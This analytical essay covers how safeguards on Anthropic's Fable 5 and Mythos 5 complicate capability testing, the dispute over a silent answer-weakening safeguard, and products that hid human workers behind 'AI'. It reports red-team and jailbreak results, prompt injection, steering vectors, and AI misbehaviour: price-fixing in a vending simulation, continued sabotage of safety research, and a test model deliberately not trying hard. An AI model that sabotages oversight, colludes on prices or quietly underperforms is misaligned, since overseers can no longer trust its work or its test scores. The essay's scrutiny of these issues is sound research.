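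The evidence for the second statement is less direct. The system card gives no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. Anthropic infers that they would nearly match Opus 4.8's because the classifiers fired consistently on these tests. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, which supports the inference well. But they took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, and the stronger model did the work until then. Anthropic did not report how useful that early work would be to an attacker.

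On subjects that rarely trigger the classifiers, the two versions score about the same. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, and both scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of those trials, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own.

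If no patch activates during a test of the product, the test also measures the underlying model. Andon Labs, an outside tester, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against other AI models, and Fable 5 was the only one to start price-fixing. No request fell back to Opus 4.8, so this finding also applies to Mythos 5.

### The audit with safeguards on

Anthropic's main alignment tests used an automated audit, in which one AI model puts another through simulated situations and scores its behaviour. The audit covered only Mythos 5, so it could not show how Fable 5's classifiers and fallback would change the results. Anthropic therefore ran a smaller audit of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 with their classifiers on. It consisted of about 440 investigations of each model, all of which tried to get help with misuse.

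Fable 5 appeared less open to misuse than the other two. More than half of its conversations fell back to Opus, so the result reflects two models and a set of classifiers working together. The audit is evidence of how Fable 5 handles people seeking harmful help, but it does not cover, for example, how often Fable 5 takes reckless shortcuts in ordinary work.

Anthropic ran no equivalent check for its agentic safety tests, which cover AI models that use tools and carry out tasks. It tested only Mythos 5, to avoid confusing the safeguards' actions with the model's. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this "a methodological mistake", because people care about agentic safety in practice. He accepted the same choice for the alignment tests, since the weights are identical.

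The complaint about agentic safety seems right, as prompt injection shows. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an AI agent will follow them. Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one outside benchmark of resistance to prompt injection, ahead of Opus 4.8. A Fable 5 user whose task falls back to Opus 4.8 may therefore be easier to attack than Mythos 5's score suggests.

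### Two measurements for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose a developer tests a product with 1,000 attempts to build a harmful program and about nine succeed. The model might succeed 88% of the time without safeguards, but the product's safeguards block 990 attempts. Or the model might succeed only 9% of the time without safeguards, and the product's safeguards block 900. The product test gives about the same result in both cases.

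If somebody then bypasses the safeguards completely, the first product would produce about 880 harmful programs from the same 1,000 attempts, and the second about 90, assuming the bypass does not make the model worse at the task. The developer needs the model's score to know how bad a failure would be, and a separate test of the safeguards to know how likely one is. If the weights are stolen, only the model's score still applies.

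A test of safeguards also depends on knowing what the model can do. Anthropic chose cyber tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. When an attacker failed to get Fable 5 to complete one, Anthropic could therefore attribute the failure to the safeguards rather than to the model's lack of skill.

The results were good but not perfect:

- UK AISI got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days it sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but it could not reliably get a long task completed.
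- In a public competition with about 100,000 attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. Two attempts worked on individual tasks. The target was Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards.
- A private competition against Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.
- Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of its tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.

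UK AISI warned that its times do not measure how strong these safeguards are relative to others, because it was still adapting its methods to long tasks. In the competitions, the attackers had no API access, so they could not heavily automate their attacks.

The 5% presumably measures blocking alone, since it could hardly be so far below Opus 4.8's result if Fable 5 had passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 blocks an attacker, they can still take one of these simpler tasks to Opus 4.8. The figure is therefore good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards protect its extra abilities, but it does not measure how much help attackers can get from Anthropic's products as a whole.

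### Did the helpful-only model hold back?

A helpful-only model is a substitute for the released one, but the two may differ in skill. Anthropic expected them to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but did not compare them directly. The helpful-only model might also keep some reluctance to help with dangerous tasks. If this makes it do worse on a weapons test without openly refusing, the developer could conclude that the model is safer than it is.

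Anthropic looked for this in 2,440 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, graded each transcript for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and researchers read the nine that scored above a threshold. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing a harmful or dual-use task but then made a real effort. In two, it decided not to try too hard at designing DNA that would evade safety screening. In the last, a model declined to game a benchmark.

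Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was small because the model's reservations did not seem to make its work materially worse, and the model usually pointed out the weaknesses in its answers. Several of the most important biology tests also used harmless tasks and the final model. These reasons are decent, but a grader that reads transcripts could miss a model that held back without showing it.

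Scores can also fall for more ordinary reasons. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable ability and below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that skipped steps the marking scheme rewarded, and did not treat the model as less capable. Such a score is safer to read as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one, and a developer that wants to rule out a danger needs several kinds of test.

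### Who gets to test the bare model

The public cannot use the helpful-only version, and only approved customers can use Mythos 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because Anthropic used configurations that its public API does not offer. The review found similar practices across the industry.

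This is a drawback, but releasing an unprotected model so that everyone could check its scores would create the danger that the tests are meant to detect. Government testing partly solves this problem. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. However, some of this testing may take place in classified settings, where the public cannot check it.

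The developer also chooses most of the outside testers, and might prefer friendly ones. In this case, Anthropic still published an unflattering result from UK AISI in its system card. UK AISI placed Mythos 5 partway through tasks in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8, although it never started sabotage in UK AISI's unprompted tests.

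One published criticism does not show how Anthropic would treat a tester it expected to be hostile. Anthropic also controls the timetable, and it released Fable 5 while UK AISI was still testing the model's cyber safeguards.

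## The case for safeguards that users cannot see, and the objections

It helps testers to know when a patch has acted, whether they want to measure the product or the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it designed one of the safeguards so that users would not know when it had acted. Anthropic described this safeguard in the system card, but dropped it within days after a public argument about whether a developer should ever weaken answers without telling users.

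### The announcement

Anthropic wrote in the system card that new interventions would "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development" (frontier LLMs are the most advanced large language models). Its examples of such development were software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many computers, and the design of chips for machine learning. Anthropic said that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

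The current system card no longer has this wording. The programmer Willison (2026) preserved most of it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a LessWrong forum essay, preserved all of it. The original text lists distillation among the subjects with visible safeguards, although some reports have since described the silent safeguard as the one against distillation.

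Users could easily have missed the announcement, which was on page 13 of a 319-page document. Anthropic's launch post listed only the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and said users would be told whenever one of these safeguards sent a request to Opus 4.8. That was true of those safeguards, but anyone who read only the post would reasonably have assumed there were no others.

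### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as three methods it might use. It did not publish the details, so the examples here are only illustrations.

Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Suppose an engineer asks how to spread a training run across 10,000 chips. The product could add a hidden sentence telling the model to stick to general principles. The engineer would get something like a textbook introduction, and might conclude that the model couldn't give a more detailed answer.

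A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that engineers add to the values inside a model's network to change its answers. They can find one by comparing those values when the model processes two kinds of text, such as expert and beginner explanations. Adding the difference pushes the model's answers towards one kind. Engineers can also adjust the strength, so an answer can become a little less expert without turning into nonsense.

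A developer could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning to train an adapter on mediocre answers about chip design, for instance, and load it only when a classifier flags a request.

With all three methods, Fable 5 still writes the whole answer, so a tester who checked a record of which model responded would see Fable 5 and find nothing wrong.

The passage gave no figure for how much worse the answers would be. According to the passage, Claude would still respond helpfully, and Anthropic expected little other change in its behaviour. That apparently took some work. In a section on the model's welfare, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase signs of distress.

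### The reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the backlash began within hours of the release. Anthropic announced late on June 10 that it would make the safeguard visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". On June 11 it rewrote the system card and recorded the change in a changelog.

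The new safeguard has the same target as the old one, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifiers flag by mistake. The rewritten card says that Anthropic put the classifiers' robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and would improve their precision later.

One commenter on the LessWrong essay had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter said the work was good enough that they would not have detected the switch without the notice.

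### The security argument

Anthropic's developer account explained the original decision in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. It said that invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, which let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives.

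The first part of this argument is that attackers learn what to avoid when they see a block. With a silent safeguard, they get an answer whether or not they triggered it, and have to work out whether the answer is any good. Checking can be expensive in AI development, because a flaw in advice about training a large model might not show up until somebody has paid for the training run. Even then, the flaw may be an ordinary mistake by the model rather than an effect of the safeguard.

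Some evidence suggests that feedback from a safeguard helps people defeat it. Anthropic gave government testers from the US and the UK direct access to its classifiers' scores, and reported that this helped them refine their attacks and find weaknesses faster. But a score contains more information than a notice that a request was blocked, and these testers also had internal documents. Their experience therefore doesn't show how much security a developer loses by giving users such a notice.

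The rest of the argument is that hidden safeguards may block fewer honest users. When attackers can learn where a classifier's threshold is, the developer has to set it more cautiously and block many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Anthropic calls this buffer a "safety margin" and says it made the margin larger for Fable 5's cyber classifiers than for earlier models. If attackers can't find the threshold, the developer can presumably use a smaller margin.

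The difference could be large. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier visible system refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 requests per million, compared with an estimated 300 per million for the silent safeguard. But the two systems had different targets, so silence may explain little of the gap. The paper also presents a newer system that resists attacks better than the old one and has far fewer false positives. Visible safeguards can therefore be both strong and precise if developers have enough time to build them, so the main advantage of silent safeguards is that they allow a model to be released sooner.

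*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises the question of why Anthropic used visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be much worse, if silence makes safeguards harder to beat. The company may have spent longer developing those classifiers. Another possible reason is that a silently weakened answer can itself be dangerous. If a hospital's security team asks Fable 5 to look for flaws and gets a deliberately poor search, the team may leave a serious flaw in place. A visible refusal would at least prompt the team to use another tool.

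It is also unclear how long hiding the safeguard would have worked against the people Anthropic was most worried about. One commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to learn within hours to recognise weakened answers. Another doubted this, because a developer that had never seen the full-strength answers would have nothing to compare the weakened ones with. The second commenter seems right that this would make weakened answers hard to recognise, but a well-funded laboratory has its own experts, who might recognise bad advice without a comparison.

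### What honest users lose

Users can't report false positives they can't see. On June 10, the reporter at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the product switched to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. The article does not establish that a complaint led to the change, but the reporter could complain only because the product showed a notice. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, complaints about false positives have made Anthropic's classifiers more precise over the years.

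Anthropic could partly make up for the lost complaints by checking flagged requests itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that all users of Fable 5 must let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. But a reviewer who sees a question about training software often can't tell whether it came from a rival company or a graduate student. The user could have told the company, but had no reason to because the safeguard was silent.

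A silent safeguard could also expand without anyone outside the company noticing. Users might find that the product had become worse at some kinds of work, but they could not tell whether the cause was a wider safeguard or an ordinary fault. The limits of the Fable 5 safeguard were unclear from the start, because AI safety research uses many of the same methods as research on making AI more capable. The LessWrong essay reports that almost none of the safety researchers its author spoke to could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, and that they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 as a result.

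Anthropic could reply that it had published both the target and the estimated rate. That is more than OpenAI did for ChatGPT's name filter, but outsiders still had no way to check whether the rate stayed at 0.03%. Goldman notes that developers had already complained earlier that year about quiet changes to Claude Code that they said made it worse.

The broadest objection is that if a few answers are secretly weakened, users have reason to doubt all of them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is misaligned. Lambert no longer felt able to trust Fable 5 for work on building models.

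An average user who blamed a hidden safeguard for a poor answer would nearly always be wrong. Suppose Fable 5 answers 5% of hard programming questions poorly for ordinary reasons. Out of 10,000 such questions, it would answer about 500 poorly for those reasons, and a safeguard that acts 0.03% of the time would weaken three more answers. The safeguard would therefore account for less than 1% of the poor answers.

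An AI laboratory would be in a very different position, because Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come mainly from a few organisations. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would act on 30% of their requests, and most of their poor answers would be deliberate. If they each sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%, still a hundred times the overall rate of 0.03%. A research group could not find out whether it was one of those organisations, so the people with most reason to worry could not take reassurance from the overall rate.

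### The problem for evaluators

According to Understanding AI, critics also feared that academics would be unable to benchmark Fable 5, especially because Anthropic was keeping the safeguard's operation secret. Evaluators could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had blocked it, while Anthropic kept the undegraded ability for itself.

If Fable 5 completed 40 of the 100 tasks in an AI research benchmark, it might be capable of only those 40, or it might be capable of 70, with a hidden safeguard spoiling the other 30. An outside evaluator would record 60 failures in both cases and could not tell which was true. Rerunning the benchmark would not help if the safeguard acted on the same tasks each time. If the safeguard were visible, the evaluator would know which 30 tasks it had affected and could report them separately.

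Anthropic, however, could run the same tasks without the safeguard and learn that the real figure was 70. The public record would then understate how useful AI had become for building better AI, and only the company benefiting from that ability would know. Governments and researchers especially want to measure this ability because it affects how quickly all of AI's other abilities improve.

An evaluator could also draw a false conclusion about the model's character. Safety researchers test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that a model with one of these patches would look much the same from outside, except that the company would have made the decision to underperform. A careful tester might find real evidence of underperformance and attribute it to the weights when a steering vector had caused it.

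In Anthropic's defence, closed products have always had hidden layers, so outsiders' scores never measured the model alone. The silent safeguard made this problem worse. A hidden layer's effect on a test depends on what the layer does. A hidden instruction about tone will probably have little effect on a mathematics score, and ChatGPT's name filter at least produced an error that a tester could notice. Anthropic designed its safeguard to reduce a particular skill without leaving any sign, so it would have distorted the results most on tests of that skill.

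Some outsiders did test the model without it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some in research and development. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR said a more confident assessment would need more time and more information from Anthropic.

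So the objection does not apply to every evaluator, but the exception depended on an invitation from the developer. A university researcher with an ordinary account would not have had access to Mythos 5 or been told that the safeguard had acted. Even invited evaluators are constrained, since METR and similar bodies lack the time and model access for rigorous testing, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

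The reversal largely met the objection about evaluation, although it left evaluators with extra work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event and not in the answer itself, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done a task. The silent safeguard would have left no record for them to find.

### Withholding help and hiding it

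The complaint that Anthropic kept the full ability for itself applies to the visible safeguard too, because a rival who sees a notice still doesn't get Fable 5's help. Much of the anger in June was about this unequal access, which is a separate issue from secrecy.

Anthropic said it withheld help because the help might speed up other developers, who could build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It admitted that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical safeguard also works on people who ignore the ban.

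Goldman quotes two critics who thought the policy concentrated power. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, told followers that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance between them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

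Willison and Lambert both objected to the secrecy but differed over visible safeguards. Willison welcomed the visible safeguard but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals. Lambert had called the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology consistent and within Anthropic's rights, and had asked why AI research did not have one too. When Anthropic introduced one, Interconnects added a note praising the quick change but saying it had not fully repaired the broken trust.

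The dispute over withholding would be hard to settle with a test, because the answer depends on how much Fable 5 would speed up Anthropic's rivals, whether they would be more careless than Anthropic, and who should have the authority to decide. Anthropic had not seen AI double the pace of its own progress in any sustained way, which weakens the case for urgency, but a smaller speed-up could still matter in a close race.

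The dispute over secrecy is easier to test, because Anthropic defended silence as a trade-off between security and false positives. Approved testers could attack two copies of a product that have the same classifier and differ only in whether they show a notice. Silence would be very valuable if the notice cut the time needed to get reliable, full-strength help from three months to three days, but the main argument for it would fail if both copies took about three months to break.

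The developer would also need to compare false positives fairly. It could adjust a visible and a silent safeguard until they resisted attackers equally well, then ask a sample of flagged users what they had been working on. In June, Anthropic said that the silent version would have very few false positives and that the visible one might have more, but its statements included no rate for either and no measure of how much worse the weakened answers were. The severity matters because 300 slightly vague answers would do less harm than 300 with serious errors.

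The loss of trust can also be measured, at least roughly. A developer could tell one group of volunteers that a silent safeguard might affect their work, tell another that they would be notified of any intervention, and then give both groups the same unweakened answers. If the first group threw away many more good answers, or spent hours checking them, that would count against silent safeguards even if they almost never acted. These results would show whether Anthropic was right to expect silence to spare honest users more trouble than it caused, but they would not persuade someone who believes that a company should never secretly give a paying customer worse work.

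## Products in which hidden people did the work

Hidden workers usually make a machine look more capable than it is, because they can finish the tasks it fails, whereas Fable 5's silent safeguard could make a model look weaker than it was. A company that uses hidden workers may still be making true claims. If it promises customers that its app will buy the right pair of shoes, it keeps that promise whether software or a clerk places the order. But if it also tells investors that the software places orders by itself, when clerks place some of them, that statement is false.

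### The Wizard-of-Oz method

In the early 1980s, researchers who studied how people use computers sometimes hid a person in the experiment. The psychologist John Kelley described one such experiment in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (1984). He wanted to build a calendar program that office workers could use by typing ordinary English. At first he had no working program, so volunteers typed requests at a terminal, believing that a computer understood them, while Kelley supplied the replies out of sight. He used the volunteers' words to build the program's dictionary and stepped in less often as the program improved. The method is called Wizard of Oz, after the film character who turns out to be a man working levers behind a curtain.

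The deception was legitimate because Kelley was studying the volunteers. People may choose different words when they think a computer is reading, so he could learn which words they would choose only if they believed one was. Readers of the research knew about the wizard. A success rate from the first sessions would have measured Kelley's own work, but he stopped helping before he tested the finished program, which handled between 86% and 97% of requests correctly, depending on the criterion.

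A start-up can use people in the same way, to find out whether customers want a service before paying engineers to automate it. This gives the start-up evidence of demand, but not yet evidence that the service can be automated.

### Nate

Albert Saniger founded the shopping app Nate in 2018. A customer who found sneakers on any retailer's website could supposedly tap once, and Nate's AI would choose the size, enter the address and card details, and confirm the order. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced securities and wire fraud charges against him in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, also sued him. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, so this account is the government's and has not been established.

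According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger told one investor that neural networks processed the purchases and that an average order took 10 seconds. Nate called itself "a digital assistant able to transact online without human intervention" in a document for another investor.

The second investor asked what the failure rate was "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". In February 2020 Saniger answered that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. He excluded problems such as declined cards and out-of-stock goods. An order completed by a worker could also count as a success, but Saniger was answering a question about human involvement and introduced the figures as being about "the automation piece only". The SEC alleges that workers were completing virtually every order by hand at the time.

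Prosecutors said the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told Saniger in a Slack message that the rate was "essentially zero". Hundreds of contractors, known as "purchasing assistants", did the work in a call centre in the Philippines.

Most of Nate's own staff apparently did not know. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that Saniger told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, saying the data was a trade secret. According to the SEC, he also told the automation engineers not to discuss the AI's progress with other employees.

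Investors who tried the app learned little from it. An employee of one fund used it to buy something from an online shop, the purchase appeared to go through, and the employee believed Saniger's description. The SEC alleges that he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly. Investors' orders were therefore a poor sample even of the call-centre service that ordinary customers got.

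In the autumn of 2021, before the holiday shopping season, Saniger had his engineers write bots, simple programs that can complete purchases only on websites they have been prepared for. The SEC accepts that a significant portion of orders then went through without manual work. The automation rate was no longer zero, but in the SEC's view the claim about AI was still false. Saniger had warned investors in the first pitch document that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or changes its design. A bot's performance on today's websites is weak evidence of how it will perform on next month's, so a buyer needs to know what kind of software did the work as well as how much of the work it did.

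Nate raised about $42 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares. In June 2022 the news site The Information cast doubt on the company's AI. According to *The First Real Test* (2026), a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Saniger allegedly still maintained that people completed purchases only in "edge cases". After failing to close its next funding round, Nate shut down in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything.

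MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December that Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond that let him live in Spain. In June 2026 both cases were still at an early stage, with pretrial motions in the criminal case due in September and a conference set for November 5. Quinn Emanuel describes it as the first case about false AI claims to head towards trial instead of a settlement. A verdict would give companies a better idea of when they can legally call a product "automated".

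### What a success rate can hide

The automation rate is the share of tasks a product completes without a person doing any of the work. A success rate counts a completed task whoever completed it. Suppose software alone handles a fraction m of the tasks and gets a fraction s of them right, while people get a fraction h of the rest right. The product's success rate is then

ms + (1 − m)h.

A tester who sees only the results learns the overall success rate, which depends on three unknowns: the software's accuracy, the workers' accuracy and the share of tasks each handled. A 96% success rate could come from software that does every task with 96% accuracy, from an equally accurate call centre, or from many mixtures of the two.

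Now suppose the company reveals a little more. Out of 1,000 orders, 960 came out right, and people did the work on 700. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 failures could be among the 300 orders the software handled alone, so it got between 260 and 300 right, an automation rate of 26% to 30%.

The software's success rate without help is harder to work out. If it attempted every order and people took over only where it failed, it would have completed 26% to 30% by itself. But the company might have sent orders to people for another reason, such as a rule that a person must place every order over $50. In that case, the software might have been able to complete all 700 orders that went to people, so its success rate could be anywhere from 26% to 100%. The tester can't settle this by looking at the 300 orders the software handled, because they may have been the easy ones.

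To narrow the range, the company could take a random 100 of the 700 orders that people handled and run them through a copy of the product with no human help and no real money at stake. If the software got 20 right, it could probably have completed about 140 of the 700. Its unaided success rate would then be roughly 40% to 44%, give or take about five points for chance.

The difference also matters to somebody who only wants shoes, once demand grows. Suppose that a worker takes four minutes over an order and earns $12 an hour, while the software costs two cents an order:

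| | 1,000 orders a day | 10,000 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that people handle | 700 | 7,000 |
| Workers needed, on eight-hour shifts | 6 | 59 |
| Daily cost with these workers | about $570 | about $5,700 |
| Daily cost if software did everything | $20 | $200 |

An average order costs about 57 cents when the workers are included. If the company charges 50 cents, it loses money at either volume. An investor who thinks the product is automatic expects a profit of 48 cents an order. The average order also takes at least 2.8 minutes, however fast the software is.

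If demand rises tenfold overnight, the six workers can still handle only 720 orders a day, and 6,280 customers have to wait. The share of orders completed correctly on the same day drops from 96% to between 33% and 37%, even though the software has not changed. A test at low volume would not have revealed this risk.

According to the indictment quoted by PhilSTAR Life, a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 left Nate with a backlog of purchases, which led Saniger to have a second call centre set up in Romania. But *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025) reports that investors were told the product could scale because it did not need people.

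### Presto and the people who didn't count

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. It told investors that the system completed more than 95% of orders without intervention. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in. It did not count interventions by the people it had hired in the Philippines and India.

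Presto introduced the first version of its own technology in September 2022. Speech recognition turned the customer's words into text, a remote worker read the text and entered the order, and the system read back a confirmation. Workers entered every order in this version, and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began to pilot in June 2023.

One executive objected in January 2023 that Presto was advertising an accuracy of over 95% when the AI was doing "NONE of the work". This was a slight exaggeration, since the software did transcribe what customers said. But every order needed a person, so the automation rate was zero. A system can therefore automate some useful steps and still have an automation rate of zero, so a company with such a system should report which steps the software performs.

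Presto's measure is reasonable for a restaurant manager, who wants to know whether the staff can keep cooking. An investor estimating Presto's wage bill also needs to know about the remote workers. The company's mistake was to use "non-intervention" interchangeably with "automated order completion", although several executives had warned that such terms could mislead. Some of the rates also came from restaurants using technology owned by a supplier, Hi Auto, and Presto had not checked those rates.

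Presto's first correction was also wrong. After learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto disclosed in November 2023 that over 70% of orders needed a human agent. Four weeks later it said that this figure covered only the few pilot locations, and that at most restaurants every order needed one. It also reported that the non-intervention rate, which still counted only interventions by restaurant staff, averaged 85% and reached 95% only at certain restaurants. Presto settled with the SEC in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings.

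### Amazon's Just Walk Out

In shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers pick up their goods and leave while cameras and sensors work out the bill. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarises a report by The Information that more than 1,000 remote employees labelled video for training and reviewed cases where the system failed. In mid-2022 the system reportedly needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50.

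Tabla, a Singapore newspaper, reported a slightly different version, in which workers in India had to verify about 700 of every 1,000 transactions. The two versions are not equivalent, because one difficult basket could need several reviews. The figure also came from a single unnamed source.

Amazon called the reports "erroneous" in an online post, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports*. A spokesperson said the staff mainly annotated video to improve the system and might also validate "a small minority" of visits when the software could not determine with confidence what a customer had taken.

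Both sides could be partly right. The figure was for 2022 and Amazon was replying in 2024, when the system may have needed less help. More importantly, only some of the human work lowers the automation rate. A worker who decides whether a customer took one yoghurt or two does part of the cashier's job, while one who labels last week's video to train the software does not help with last week's bill. To settle the dispute, Amazon would have to publish the share of bills that a person checked or decided before the customer was charged.

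Fortune reported in January 2026 that Amazon was giving up its Go stores, which introduced Just Walk Out, but had sold the system to more than 360 third-party locations. Those sales are good evidence that other businesses want the service, but they don't show how much of it runs without people.

### Was Builder.ai really 700 engineers?

Builder.ai, a London start-up originally called Engineer.ai, sold a service for making apps. In August 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had exaggerated its AI and that human engineers did most of the work. The company had already disclosed its use of people by advertising "human-assisted AI", so the dispute was about how much the software contributed.

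After Builder.ai became insolvent in May 2025, a claim spread online that its AI assistant had really been 700 engineers in India pretending to be a machine. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, rejected this in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* (2025) after speaking to former employees. They said the company had built real software on top of commercial language models and had also used large numbers of outside developers to build customers' apps.

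Orosz's version is more convincing, partly because people could hardly have typed long passages of code as quickly as a language model does. The 2019 allegation could still be true, because it concerned an earlier product. A large engineering staff doesn't prove much by itself, because a company that builds apps would employ developers anyway. People sometimes suspect hidden workers too readily, as a critic did in 2022 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

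### Doctors who step back in stages

A company can also disclose human help from the start and plan to reduce it. On October 5, 2026, a pilot began in Utah in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

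For the first 100 patients the automation rate is zero, as it was in Presto's first version, but here the rate is known. This early stage can also produce evidence about the AI by itself if Nolla records what the AI proposed before the physician saw it. Suitable treatment for 100 patients would show only how well the AI and the physicians worked together. If the physicians changed none of the AI's 100 choices, that would be evidence about the AI itself, provided they checked each one properly and did not just click "approve".

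Even with no errors in 100 independent cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without an error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so a perfect record would not show that it could safely prescribe tablets.

The change at the 101st patient matters more than the later one. For the first 100 patients, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. After that, a physician who reviews a prescription can only correct it once it has been issued. Nolla should report results for each stage separately, because an average over all 500 patients would mix two products with different safeguards.

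### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless taxis also get help from people. When a car encounters something confusing, such as a lane blocked by a delivery van, it can send a question to a remote worker. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, said in 2024 that its remote staff answer questions and suggest routes while the car's software controls the driving.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that then competed with Waymo, gave figures in November 2023 that are old but show how much a measure of human help depends on the unit used. Cruise said that its cars requested remote help about every four or five miles, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that they received it 2% to 4% of the time. The cars therefore drove unassisted at least 96% of the time, but if requests came at random, about two-thirds of five-mile trips would include at least one. Vogt added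 that the cars often requested help before they were certain to need it, and resolved many of the requests themselves before a person looked. The number of requests therefore overstates how often people helped, but the size of the overstatement can't be calculated from Cruise's figures.

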